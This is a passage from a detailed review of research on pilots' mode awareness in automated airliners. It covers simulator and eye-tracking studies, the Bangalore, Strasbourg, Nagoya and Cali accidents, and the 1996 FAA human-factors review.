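The researchers picked these events because other pilots had already had trouble with them, so the failure rates don't show how often pilots make mistakes on real flights. The sample was also small. It included only six newcomers, so each one changes that group's percentages by 17 points. All the pilots were volunteers who flew the same type of aircraft, though Sarter and Woods later studied Airbus A320 pilots too.

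Each pilot also flew without a real colleague who might have supplied a missing step. Suppose that 20 percent of pilots would disconnect the autothrottle, as in this sample, and that airlines pair pilots at random. The chance that neither pilot in a crew would think of it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, compared with 80 percent for one pilot alone. This calculation assumes that one pilot's gaps are unrelated to the other's, which is optimistic if both had the same training.

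The trainer had working cockpit instruments but no motion or outside view, and the researchers told the pilots not to hurry. This probably made the tasks easier than they would be on a busy flight. Asking questions aloud could also make pilots look better because, as Sarter and Woods pointed out in a discussion of research methods, a question reminds the pilot of a subject and signals that it is relevant. Three pilots remembered the autothrottle once someone mentioned it. But asking for every possible method may have led pilots to suggest ones they would never use. The researchers did not videotape the flights, because they believed pilots and their unions would not agree to it, so nobody could check the observer's record afterwards.

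In a later and much larger study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain in writing why a properly working autoflight system had done something unexpected. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. In one scenario, a pilot selects a new altitude after the capture phase has begun, and the aircraft keeps climbing. Of the 89 pilots who received it, 42 percent gave no acceptable explanation. In another, an aircraft misses its altitude restrictions even though the pilot has programmed the descent properly, and 61 percent could not explain why. The easiest scenario, which only 9 percent failed to explain, was an aircraft overshooting the localizer after a sharp turn. This can also happen when a pilot is flying by hand.

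Neither flying hours, experience with automation, nor the source of training predicted how well pilots did. The study doesn't directly repeat the earlier tests, because Mauro and colleagues used a questionnaire instead of a simulator and some scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time. But it makes it less likely that the gaps were peculiar to 20 volunteers on one type of aircraft. The evidence on whether pilots misjudged their own knowledge is more mixed. Fewer than 5 percent said they knew only a small or very small amount about automation, which looks overconfident given their answers. But those who considered the FMS more predictable also tended to explain its behavior better, so their confidence had some basis.

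## 1990–1996: Accidents in highly automated airliners and the FAA review

In the 1993 simulator study, pilots could be wrong about a mode without being harmed. Between 1990 and 1995, four crews of highly automated airliners lost control of the flight path near the ground or mountains, and 602 people died. The crews made different mistakes, and in one case investigators never established whether the pilots had misread the mode.

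### Bangalore: a mode the crew had identified

Indian Airlines Flight 605, an Airbus A320, crashed short of the runway at Bangalore on 14 February 1990, killing 92 of the 146 people aboard. The inquiry led by High Court judge Bhat ruled out sabotage and any failure of the structure, engines or systems (*Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN*, 1990). The weather was clear, and a pilot on the first of ten check flights to qualify as captain was flying by hand while a check pilot in the right seat worked the mode panel. The autothrust and both flight directors were on.

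In open descent the engines stay at idle, so a pilot flying by hand has to follow the flight director's bars to hold the speed. If the pilot ignores the bars and raises the nose to reach the runway, the aircraft loses speed and the autothrust does not add thrust. Switching off both flight directors makes the autothrust hold the target speed again, but switching off only one leaves the engines at idle and just clears the bars from that pilot's display.

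The FAA's *Airbus A320-231* reconstructs the accident from the inquiry's material and describes the approach using the times in seconds from the flight recorder. The target speed was 132 knots.

| Recorder time (seconds) | Height above ground (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 292 | 600 | 136 | Altitude capture engages |
| 295 | 512 | – | Autothrust stops holding speed |
| 302 | 400 | 129 | Automatic height callout |
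| 306 | 300 | 125 | Check pilot remarks on open descent |
| 316 | 200 | 118 | Automatic height callout |
| 323 | 125 | 106 | Flying pilot says they are going down |
| 330 | 0 | 113 | First impact, on a golf course |

At second 295 the flying pilot asked for "700 feet rate of descent". The Indian government concluded that the check pilot had most probably turned the altitude knob instead of the nearby vertical speed knob, setting an altitude of 700 feet. The ground there is about 2,900 feet above sea level, so the target would have been about 2,200 feet below the runway. The system could engage open descent when the selected altitude was below the aircraft.

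The court was less sure of this explanation, which it discussed as probable. It held that nobody could identify why the mode engaged, because the recorder did not store the selected altitude or the panel settings. Another possibility was that the check pilot had started turning the knob up towards 6,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned landing, and quickly turned it back. The flying pilot had already asked for 6,000 feet twice. If the check pilot had set that altitude, the aircraft could not have entered open descent, because the mode needs a target altitude below the aircraft.

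The voice recording shows that the crew noticed the open descent, though late, whereas Sarter and Woods had described it as unnoticed. At second 306, about 11 seconds after the thrust began to fall, the check pilot said, "You are descending on idle open descent, ha, all this time." According to the court, pushing the thrust levers fully forward would still have saved the aircraft at second 320, so at least one pilot knew the mode for 14 seconds while the crew could still recover.

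They spent that time on the flight directors. The flying pilot switched his off, and the check pilot remarked that his own was still on. The court of inquiry's findings and analysis conflict on what happened next, though the engines stayed at idle in both accounts. The court found that a pilot probably tried to switch off the second flight director and it failed to respond. Elsewhere in its analysis, the court argued that nobody had pressed the button, because a pilot who had would have looked for the result and commented when nothing changed.

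The displays had shown the problem from the start. The annunciator showed the mode, and the speed scale had a trend arrow pointing to the speed the aircraft would reach in ten seconds. The court called this display excellent, but neither pilot mentioned speed while it fell by about a knot per second. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Indian Airlines Accident Report*, which sets the court's findings beside the government's replies, includes several findings about weaker cues. Open descent appeared in green, like any normal mode, even at a height where it was dangerous. No warning sounded when the autothrust brought the engines to idle on approach. On most airliners, the thrust levers move as the autothrottle changes the thrust, but on the A320 they stay still, so the crew had to read the engine display to know the thrust.

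A protection against stalling finally commanded full thrust 6.7 seconds before impact. The engines needed about eight seconds to get there from idle.

The court blamed the pilots for failing to move the throttles even though they knew which mode was engaged. The government put more weight on speed, which it thought the pilots had neglected while trying to find out why the mode had engaged. Both accounts fit the recording, and both suggest that naming a mode is a weak test of mode awareness. The check pilot named the mode correctly, but there is no sign that either pilot connected it with the falling speed until about seven seconds before impact.

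### Strasbourg: two meanings of "33"

On the night of 20 January 1992, another A320, Air Inter Flight 148 from Lyon, flew into a mountain about ten nautical miles from the runway at Strasbourg. Eighty-seven of the 96 people aboard died. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) presents a commission's nearly two-year investigation of the aircraft's descent at 3,300 feet per minute, when the approach called for about 800.

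When a controller warned the crew of a delay, they switched from their planned approach to one they would fly without a radio beam to guide their descent, and they accepted radar guidance to shorten it. The captain briefed a descent path of 3.3 degrees.

On the A320's panel, one button switches between two pairs of references: heading and vertical speed, or track (the direction the aircraft moves over the ground) and flight path angle (the slope of its path). The same knob and window serve both vertical speed and path angle, so turning the knob to "33" selects 3,300 feet per minute with the first pair and 3.3 degrees with the second. Pilots can't feel the difference either. The commission's figures imply that each click of the knob is worth 100 feet per minute or a tenth of a degree, so both settings take 33 clicks from zero, one more than a full turn.

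The descent rate for a given path angle depends on speed. In feet per minute, with ground speed in knots,

vertical speed = 101.3 × ground speed × tan(path angle)

At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent path requires a descent rate of about 820 feet per minute. This is 101.3 × 140 × 0.0577, where 101.3 converts knots to feet per minute and 0.0577 is the tangent of 3.3 degrees.

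| Meaning of "33" | Descent rate at 140 knots | Path angle at 140 knots | Descent rate at 190 knots | Path angle at 190 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path angle of 3.3 degrees | 820 ft/min | 3.3° | 1,110 ft/min | 3.3° |
| Vertical speed of 3,300 ft/min | 3,300 ft/min | 13.1° | 3,300 ft/min | 9.7° |

The aircraft hit the mountain at an airspeed of 190 knots, on a descent path of about 11 degrees, according to the commission. A headwind makes the path steeper than the still-air figure in the table. During the steady descent, the aircraft dropped roughly 40 feet further below the path the captain had briefed every second.

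This match between the numbers makes a mode error an attractive explanation, but the commission did not prove one. It built a tree of every cause it could think of, eliminated branches using the recorders and the wreckage, and was left with three hypotheses:

- The pilots believed they had selected path angle. They had either forgotten to change the mode or pressed a nearby button that changes the altitude units. The commission rated this "quite probable".
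- The captain knew that the system was in vertical speed mode but dialled in the "33" he remembered from his briefing, without thinking about the units. The commission also rated this "quite probable".
- The crew did everything correctly, but the mode button failed or the panel passed a corrupted value to the autopilot. The commission rated this "not very probable".

Only the first of these is a loss of mode awareness. In the second, the captain knows the mode but enters a number that belongs to another one. In the third, the pilots make no error in setting up the descent. The commission could not dismiss the third explanation because, eight months after the accident, a faulty memory chip corrupted the descent values on one A320 three times.

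The commission preferred the first two explanations partly for statistical reasons. Incident reports suggested that crews made an undetected error of the first kind about once in 100,000 flying hours. At that rate, crews would have made about 14 such errors in the 1.4 million hours that airlines had flown the A320 by the end of 1992, whereas only one panel was known to have had the memory fault. The commission warned that such reports always undercount. It had better evidence about the autopilot's mode than about the pilots' beliefs, and concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in heading and vertical speed mode throughout the last turn and the descent.

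The descent began 58 seconds before impact. About 40 seconds before impact, the vertical speed pointer was at its limit, and both it and the digital figure had turned amber and stayed amber. Nobody on the voice recording mentions the rate of descent. Both pilots were occupied with the turn towards the runway, which the captain had made too tight, and an unsteady signal from the radio beacon may have added to their work. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain noticed the airspeed rising and extended the airbrakes, but he did not ask why an aircraft on a gentle approach should be speeding up.

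Nine miles from the beacon, the aircraft was about 550 feet below the minimum altitude. The co-pilot did not make the height check that would have revealed this. Two seconds later, the captain said they would have to watch that the aircraft didn't descend, which the commission thought was possibly his first concern about height. The co-pilot was then reporting their position relative to the approach course, and the captain's attention probably returned to that. Air Inter had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning system, so the only automatic alert was the radio altimeter's callout of "two hundred" a second before impact.

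Both pilots were new to the A320, with about 160 and 60 hours on it. The commission cited a 1993 estimate by the psychologist René Amalberti that pilots need about 800 hours on an aircraft of this generation to form a clear idea of what they do and don't know about it. The pilots in the simulator study averaged more than that and still had gaps in their knowledge, so the estimate is at best a minimum. The A320 was the first airliner with an automatic path angle mode, and Air Inter's crews rarely used it.

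The commission could not show that the panel's layout had caused an error on this flight. It concluded, in findings reproduced by the accident database Aviation Safety Network, that the design of the vertical mode controls could have contributed and that it tended to make certain errors more likely.

### Nagoya: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, was approaching Nagoya when the first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally operated the go lever. The lever starts a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away from the runway. The thrust increased and the flight director switched to go-around mode. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found from the voice recording that the captain recognized what had happened and told the first officer to disengage it.

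The crew did not leave go-around mode. Some seconds later, someone engaged the autopilots, which began to fly the go-around. Investigators could not establish why the autopilots were engaged. A plausible reason is that the crew hoped they would bring the aircraft back to the approach path.

The control column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal tail. The autopilot can also tilt the whole horizontal tail, or stabilizer, to relieve the load on the elevators. The first officer pushed the column forward to descend to the runway, while the autopilot, which was set to climb, tilted the stabilizer from about 5 degrees nose-up to about 12, near its limit. For a while the two inputs roughly cancelled out, and the aircraft kept descending.

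The pilots then disconnected the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. As the speed fell, the stall protection commanded full thrust, which also raised the nose because the engines were under the wings. The captain took over, found that he could not hold the nose down, and decided to go around after all. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people aboard died.

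A fairly light push on the control wheel could release altitude hold on Eastern 401's L-1011, but in this A300's go-around mode, the autopilot stayed connected however hard the pilot pushed. A pilot can hardly infer either rule from the feel of the column, and expecting one when the other applies is dangerous.

The annunciator showed go-around mode and the captain had named it, so this crew also misunderstood what the mode would do. The Japanese commission concluded that the crew did not sufficiently understand the mode change or what happened when a pilot overrode the autopilot, and that unclear passages in Airbus's manual had contributed. The heavy control column and the position of the trim wheel were signs of the conflict with the autopilot, but there was no direct warning that the stabilizer was moving out of trim. Pilots of earlier Airbus aircraft had got into similar struggles and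 recovered. In 1993 Airbus had offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed the column hard enough in go-around mode, but it was not mandatory and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

### Cali: the right mode and the wrong beacon

American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali in Colombia on the night of 20 December 1995. The crew accepted a controller's offer of a straight-in approach to a different runway from the one they had planned, which left them little time to prepare. The new route led past a beacon called Tulua to another called Rozo, near the runway.

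The captain made two mistaken entries in the FMS. He made the first before the controller offered the new approach, when he misunderstood a clearance to Cali as permission to fly there directly and entered a direct course. The FMS removed the points in between, including Tulua, from the displayed route, so Tulua was missing when the crew later needed it. After they had accepted the new approach, the captain tried to set a course for Rozo and typed "R", the letter printed beside Rozo on the approach chart. The navigation database used that letter for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá more than 100 nautical miles away, and listed Rozo only if a pilot typed the whole name. The captain selected the first beacon on the list and executed the change, and the aircraft began a wide left turn towards the mountains east of the valley.

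Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronáutica Civil, led the investigation. Data recovered from the FMS memory confirmed the entry. Investigators attributed it to the captain because he was handling the FMS while the first officer flew. They could not tell from the recordings what either pilot was looking at when the captain accepted the entry.

The crew correctly believed that the autopilot was in lateral navigation mode, but they were wrong about its stored target, the beacon it was flying to. Understanding the modes perfectly would not have helped them, nor would a clearer annunciator, because the code for lateral navigation is the same whichever beacon the aircraft is flying to. Evidence of the error was in the new route on the map display, the beacon's coordinates and the changing heading. The forgotten cruise altitude that a 737 crew described to Sarter and Woods was the same kind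 of error.

The pilots could have detected the difference as soon as the entry turned the aircraft away from the runway. They noticed after about a minute and turned back to the right, but they had kept descending and were below the peaks between them and the valley. When the ground proximity warning sounded, they applied full thrust and pulled up but did not retract the speedbrakes they had extended for the descent. The aircraft hit the mountain about 12 seconds after the warning began, and 159 of the 163 people aboard died.

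The investigators mainly criticized the crew for continuing a hurried approach when they no longer knew where they were, and for not going back to basic radio navigation. They also found that the way the FMS dropped points from the display and the mismatch between names in the database and on the charts contributed to the accident. The crew's belief about "R" came from a published chart and was reasonable, so it is harder to attribute to poor training than a misunderstanding about a mode.

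### The FAA team of 1996

After Nagoya, the FAA set up a Human Factors Team to study how crews worked with modern flight decks. Kathy Abbott, Stephen Slotte and Donald Stimson led the team, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and the European aviation authorities, with advisers from universities. The team examined accidents, incident reports and research, and consulted manufacturers, airlines and pilots about aircraft from Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. It published its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, in June 1996.

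Two of the advisers, Woods and Sarter, had run the simulator study. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), they recall that the work let them discuss their results with line pilots, training managers and manufacturers. Because they advised the team, its findings do not independently confirm the simulator study's results. But the team also drew on accidents and reports from airlines, which are separate evidence.

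The FAA team found weaknesses in how crews managed the automation and kept track of their situation, including the mode, flight path and terrain. These weaknesses occurred to varying degrees across manufacturers and airlines, and in aircraft types that had never had a serious accident. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, cites the team's account of gaps in pilots' understanding of the equipment's capabilities, limits, modes and operating principles.

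Sherry and colleagues, from Honeywell, NASA and two universities, described one way the equipment itself could produce such gaps. On the autopilot they analysed, the annunciator showed the same pair of codes when the aircraft was climbing towards its assigned altitude and when it was flying away from it. Even a pilot who knew every code had to check other information to tell the two situations apart. The researchers derived a training program from the autopilot's software so that pilots could practise such distinctions, but had not yet compared it with ordinary training.

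The 1996 review made 51 recommendations. The main ones fall into a few groups:

- **Autopilot behaviour.** Regulators should deal with autopilots that create a hazard when a pilot overrides them, and with mode changes and low speeds that crews can miss.
- **Certification.** Regulators should evaluate how crews will use a new flight deck, including the errors they are likely to make, and should employ people qualified to do this.
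- **Training and procedures.** Airlines should give pilots a clear policy on when to use automation, and teach them how it behaves as well as which buttons to press.
- **Terrain and navigation data.** Crews should have better displays of terrain, and the names in navigation databases should match those on charts.

The FAA slowly adopted some of these recommendations as regulations. In 2000 it required airliners to carry a terrain warning system that looks ahead of the aircraft, which the Cali investigation had also prompted. In 2006 it revised the certification rule for flight guidance systems, 14 C.F.R. § 25.1329. Besides setting requirements for mode displays, the revised rule forbids an autopilot to create a potential hazard when a pilot applies force against it, as happened at Nagoya. In 2013 the FAA issued § 25.1302, which requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously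 as far as it matters for the crew's tasks. These rules chiefly govern new designs, so aircraft that were already certified could keep flying for decades without meeting them. Recommendations on training and on the FAA's own expertise are harder to assess, because an airline or agency can adopt them in part.

### "Performed as designed"

Manufacturers disputed much of this criticism. After Bangalore, Airbus expected investigators to find no fault, according to a headline in Australian Aviation's *Bangalore Airbus Accident Report* (1990). Woods and Sarter later collected designers' replies to evidence of trouble between crews and automation. Designers said that the system had "performed as designed", that the crew had behaved erratically, and that the logic was clear to them and the people who didn't follow it were too old or too set in their ways. Woods and Sarter also quote a 1997 industry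 paper in which La Burthe attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" partly to "clear misuse of automation".

The reply is largely correct about the components. Investigators found no component failure that caused the crashes at Bangalore, Nagoya or Cali, and they thought one unlikely at Strasbourg. The pilots also had information that should have alerted them. At Bangalore, the speed display was accurate and easy to read, and the Indian government pointed out that several ordinary actions would have prevented the crash. It also rejected the suggestion that nobody had foreseen the dangers of open descent, because pilots use the mode on every normal flight and are trained to monitor their speed carefully once they reach the approach path.

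According to the same government reply, Airbus had since modified the aircraft so that the autothrust would return to holding speed if the aircraft became too slow on final approach. The change shows that a system that "performed as designed" may not have been designed well, though it doesn't prove that the original design was negligent. At Nagoya, too, the manufacturer regarded the autopilot's behaviour as intended but had already developed a way to change it.

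Woods and Sarter thought it was a mistake to blame either the pilots or the automation, because the coordination between them had failed. They also warned that hindsight makes a crew look careless, because when an accident develops over several steps, there are many points at which one different action would have prevented it. The same caution applies to design changes, since it is just as easy afterwards to think of the one warning that would have saved the flight.

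Apart from the quotations from La Burthe, the designers' replies are paraphrases by critics, who don't say how many designers replied or which companies they worked for. The critics concede that some of the replies described real constraints, such as cost, regulations, and the need to stay compatible with earlier aircraft.

Researchers also differed in how they read the accident record. Sherry and colleagues wrote that no accident report had cited automation surprise as a contributing factor, though they thought the problem was widespread. That is hard to reconcile with the findings on Nagoya, unless they meant only that investigators had not used the term. The official causes were mostly things that crews failed to do, such as move a lever, check a height or abandon an approach. An airline that reads only those causes will tell its pilots to monitor more carefully. The Strasbourg commission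 doubted that this was enough. It argued that nobody can watch every process all the time, so pilots must trust a system between checks, and how often they check depends on what they believe the system will do.

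## 1995–2008: Mode changes pilots did not command, and why they went unseen

Pilots who trust the autoflight system between checks need some idea of when its mode will change, which is easy when they press the button themselves. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods (1995) argued that the established idea of mode error was too narrow for newer systems, which also changed modes when nobody had just given a command. The classic mode error is an error of commission, but crews can also make errors of omission by failing to step in when a mode changes on its own.

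### What can change a mode

Early automatic systems had few modes and changed them only on command. Each function had one mode setting, which designers could show in one fixed place, and the system responded so quickly that mistakes soon became obvious. On a highly automated airliner, several subsystems have their own modes, and pilots have to piece together the state of these subsystems from different displays. An input may take effect many minutes later. Two pilots also share the controls, sometimes with different habits, and the effect of one pilot's input can depend on what the other entered earlier.

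Mode changes can have several kinds of trigger. All of those in the table except the direct command produce indirect mode changes.

| Trigger | Example | The pilot's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Altitude hold engages when the pilot presses its button | Pressed the button a moment ago |
| Earlier target | Capture mode replaces vertical speed mode near the selected altitude | Dialled the altitude, perhaps minutes ago |
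| Sensed condition | Go-around mode becomes available on a 737-300 below 2,000 feet | Armed the autothrottle |
| Protection limit | The system abandons a climb rate that is making the aircraft too slow | Selected the rate when it was achievable |
| Side effect of an input | Open descent engages on an A320 when the pilot selects a lower altitude during capture | Changed a number, not a mode |

Pilots often didn't know the conditions for such changes. In the 1993 simulator study, only five of the 20 pilots could give the height at which go-around mode becomes available. Eight knew that it depended on height but not which height, four had no idea, and three thought it became available when the aircraft captured the glideslope.

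The A320 could enter open descent in at least three ways. A pilot could select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, pull the speed knob while the aircraft was in expedite mode, or select a lower altitude after the capture phase had begun. To anticipate the third, the pilot had to know that the aircraft was already within about 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods thought the third had happened at Bangalore, although the court of inquiry did not settle the cause.

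### A climb rate the aircraft cannot keep

A mode change triggered by a protection limit takes longer to follow, because the pilot's input is harmless when the pilot makes it. For example, using illustrative figures, an aircraft is climbing to 20,000 feet at 280 knots with the engines at climb thrust. The pilot selects vertical speed mode and 3,000 feet per minute, which the engines can sustain at low altitude, and turns to another task.

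As the air gets thinner, the engines produce less thrust. Suppose that thrust now exceeds drag by 7 percent of the aircraft's weight. At 280 knots, this is enough for a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. The active mode still has 3,000 as its target, so the autopilot raises the nose to keep that rate, and the aircraft gives up speed to gain the extra height. The speed falls at a rate of

g × (selected climb rate − sustainable climb rate) / V

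where g is the acceleration due to gravity and V is the airspeed. In this case it comes to about 0.7 knots per second, and it gets worse as the aircraft slows. The aircraft loses 60 knots in just over a minute.

The protection takes effect at, say, 220 knots. The system drops vertical speed mode and engages a mode that uses pitch to hold the airspeed, a change that pilots call a reversion. The nose comes down, and the aircraft climbs at whatever rate the engines can sustain at that speed, about 1,600 feet per minute, instead of the selected rate. A pilot who thinks it is still climbing at 3,000 feet per minute expects to cover the last 6,000 feet in two minutes, but it will take nearly four. If a controller wanted the aircraft at 20,000 feet by a certain point to keep it clear of other traffic, it may reach that point too low.

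No part has failed, and the protection has prevented a stall. To see the change coming, the pilot would have to know that the limit exists, notice the speed falling, and know which mode takes over.

Blocking unsuitable inputs would not have prevented this surprise, because 3,000 feet per minute was suitable when the pilot entered it. Requiring the whole crew to agree to every input before it takes effect could prevent it. Sarter and Woods discussed this arrangement as "management by consent", but doubted that it made sense to introduce automation to share the work and then have everyone check everything. If the system also needed approval before each protective change, the aircraft would keep losing speed while it waited for a slow answer.

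Engineers who traced the autoflight system through several generations of aircraft concluded that it had grown piece by piece, without a consistent overall structure. They measured the complexity of its mode transitions by counting the independent paths through the logic. This kind of formal analysis can find confusing transitions before anyone flies the aircraft, but finding out whether pilots notice them requires testing with pilots.

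### Three conditions for a surprise

In a handbook chapter of 1997, Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings brought these observations together, and Woods and Sarter restated the account a year later. They held that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- the system acts without an immediately preceding command,
- the user's mental model has gaps about how the system works in different situations,
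- the feedback about what the system is doing and will do next is weak.

The combination matters because a command, a good mental model or strong feedback could each make up for the lack of the others. A pilot who has just commanded a change has a reason to check the annunciator. Without a command, a pilot with a good mental model would still know that a change was due. Strong feedback could alert a pilot who had neither. In the climb example, a pilot who doesn't know about the speed limit can detect the change only from a new code on the annunciator and a slower climb.

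Woods and Sarter called feedback weak when it had low observability, meaning that the data were available but took a lot of mental work to interpret. The annunciator shows every mode change, but a pilot told them that changes "can always sneak in unless you stare at it". They judged a display by whether it helps people notice things they weren't looking for. Their account develops Norman's earlier argument about feedback.

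According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover that they have misunderstood the automation when the aircraft does something odd, and seldom from the displays that show what the automation is doing. By then they have less time to recover. For example, by pilots' rule of thumb, a descent takes about three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet. An aircraft with a ground speed of 480 knots covers eight miles a minute, so if it stays level past the point where it should have started down, it is about 2,700 feet too high after one minute and 5,300 feet too high after two. A crew that had noticed the wrong mode on the annunciator during the cruise could have corrected it before the descent was due.

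An automation surprise is worse near the ground because everything else is also happening faster. Woods and Sarter described "going sour" accidents, in which a minor event leads to a series of small misjudgements, and the crew and automation together turn a recoverable situation into a dangerous one. Most such sequences end harmlessly because somebody notices in time.

The account describes where surprises are most likely, but it doesn't cover all of them. At Cali, for example, the wrong turn followed the captain's own command. Woods and Sarter drew their three conditions from surveys, simulator flights and accidents in which the conditions tended to occur together. No study in this body of work varied them one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

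### The Airbus A320 studies

Most of the early experiments and surveys had involved Boeing aircraft with a similar approach to automation. Sarter and Woods wanted to know whether pilots had the same difficulties on the A320, whose automation could do more without the crew and had more authority over the flight. In 1997 they published a collection of automation surprises reported by A320 pilots. They also asked the pilots how they monitored the automation and what they thought of the aircraft's unusual flight controls. Like the earlier 737 survey, this collection can't show how often surprises occur.

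Sarter and Woods (2000) followed up with *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, in which A320 pilots flew a complete simulated flight. Mode errors and surprises still occurred on this more advanced aircraft, but the balance of problems seemed to have changed. There were more opportunities for pilots to step in late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable.

The two researchers suggested that this was possibly because the A320's automation was more independent and its parts were more closely coupled, so a change in one affected the others. For example, the flight directors were linked to the autothrust, a link that mattered at Bangalore. But the comparison between aircraft types is loose because the 737 experiment used different pilots and a simpler simulator. Differences in training or in the test itself could explain part of the change.

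### Where 747-400 pilots looked

Until then, researchers had mostly inferred what pilots monitored from what the pilots did or said. An eye tracker records where a person is looking from moment to moment. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk about a joint study by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, Mumaw (2000) asked whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan their instruments poorly or because they don't know what to expect from the system. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the study in 2007.

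Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each flew an hour-long trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator without motion. They used real airline checklists and procedures. An experimenter acted as the other pilot, and a controller gave instructions from another room. The researchers changed the runway, took the aircraft off its planned route and altered its cruise altitude, so that the pilots repeatedly had to get the automation back into the right mode. Three times, they also made the annunciator show a false mode. After the flight, the pilots took a test of their mental models.

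Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, report that during approaches with the autoflight system engaged, the project's pilots spent 14 percent of the time looking at the attitude indicator, 9 percent at the airspeed, 7 percent at the altitude and 2 percent at the flight mode annunciator (FMA). Two percent of a five-minute approach is six seconds. Reading a short code takes less time than following a changing value, so the low figure for the FMA isn't necessarily a sign of neglect.

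It is more revealing to check whether a pilot looked at the annunciator after a mode changed. The researchers sorted the changes into groups and counted how often a pilot had not looked within 20 seconds:

| Kind of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected the new mode | 34% |
| Automatic, and expected from the aircraft's behaviour | 31% |
| Automatic, and less expected | 40% |

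These figures complicate the three-condition account. Pilots also failed to look at about a third of the modes they had selected themselves, which suggests that the lack of a command is not the main reason changes go unseen. Expectation may matter more, since the less expected automatic changes had the worst rate, but the gap is only nine percentage points. Failing to look probably has different consequences in the two cases. Pilots who have just selected a mode at least know which one they wanted, but after an unexpected automatic change they may have no reason to think anything is different.

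Airlines often try to deal with this by having pilots call out each mode change. Mumaw and colleagues describe a 2006 test of the practice by Björklund and colleagues, in which six crews each flew from Amsterdam to London twice in a Boeing 737 simulator. The modes changed 521 times over the 12 flights, and the pilots made 146 callouts. The pilot had looked at the annunciator first in only 32 of these. In the other 114, the pilot announced the mode before checking it, presumably because they expected that mode. A callout like this can't reveal that the system has done something else. The pilots failed to look at 40 percent of the 418 changes with usable eye data within 20 seconds. This was similar to the result of the 747 study, although these were real two-pilot crews.

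In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews, with and without the autopilot. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked less at the attitude indicator and more than twice as much at the navigation display. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted in the same direction, so the two tended to neglect the same instruments rather than cover for each other.

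### Looking at a mode without understanding it

One event in the 747 study involved two vertical navigation modes and had little to do with where pilots looked. In cruise, both the path mode, which the annunciator shows as "VNAV PTH", and the altitude mode, "VNAV ALT", keep the aircraft level. At the planned descent point, the aircraft starts down by itself in path mode but stays level in altitude mode. Until then, it flies the same way in both, so a pilot can't discover the wrong mode from the aircraft's behaviour.

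The 20 pilots ended up in altitude mode during the cruise. Four made sure they were back in path mode before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the "VNAV ALT" code and did nothing about it. The remaining seven did not look at the code, or the eye tracker lost their gaze.

The false annunciations had a similar result. The researchers displayed each one for several minutes during a phase of flight in which it was inappropriate. Eleven pilots looked at the first, ten at the second and ten at the third, but in those 31 cases only one pilot called out the mode as wrong. A pilot may have noticed the code and kept quiet, especially if the aircraft was flying normally, but altitude mode had real consequences and most of the pilots let those happen too.

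Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, explain why a look proves so little. Between looking at a code and acting on it, a pilot has to notice it, understand it and work out what will follow. Any of these steps can fail:

- **Noticing.** A pilot can look at a display while thinking about something else or listening to a complicated radio message. People also overlook things they don't expect. In a well-known experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the viewers who were busy following the action in a video missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through it.
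- **Understanding.** A pilot may read "ALT" correctly without knowing how that mode differs from "PTH".
- **Predicting.** A pilot may know the difference in principle but fail to connect it with the descent half an hour later. This is another form of inert knowledge.

The gaze record is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A more noticeable signal might help a distracted pilot but would not help one who doesn't know what the code means, so the researchers also asked the pilots how each vertical navigation mode behaves. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that hard-to-read feedback and gaps in understanding both contributed, so the answer to Mumaw's question was both looking and knowing. Mumaw and Billman are more cautious about the nine pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT", saying that either a lack of awareness or a lack of understanding might explain their inaction. Many of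 the pilots whose aircraft stayed level said they were surprised and did not understand why.

Gaze data can also understate pilots' awareness. People pick up movement at the edge of their vision, although they are unlikely to read a small code this way. A pilot who checks the FMA after 25 seconds counts as having missed the change. Mumaw and colleagues also question whether eye trackers are precise enough to assign a glance reliably to an area as small as the FMA.

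Researchers have not found a scanning pattern that identifies a good pilot. In one A320 study, the four pilots who flew a manual approach best spent more time looking at the attitude indicator than the other 16 did. In a study of an automated 737 approach that pilots should have abandoned, those who continued had looked at the attitude indicator more than those who abandoned the approach. Mumaw and Billman suggest that a pilot's actions may be the best evidence of awareness, because a correct and timely action usually means that every earlier step has worked. However, the pilot may only be following a habit.

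### "Loss of mode awareness" as an explanation

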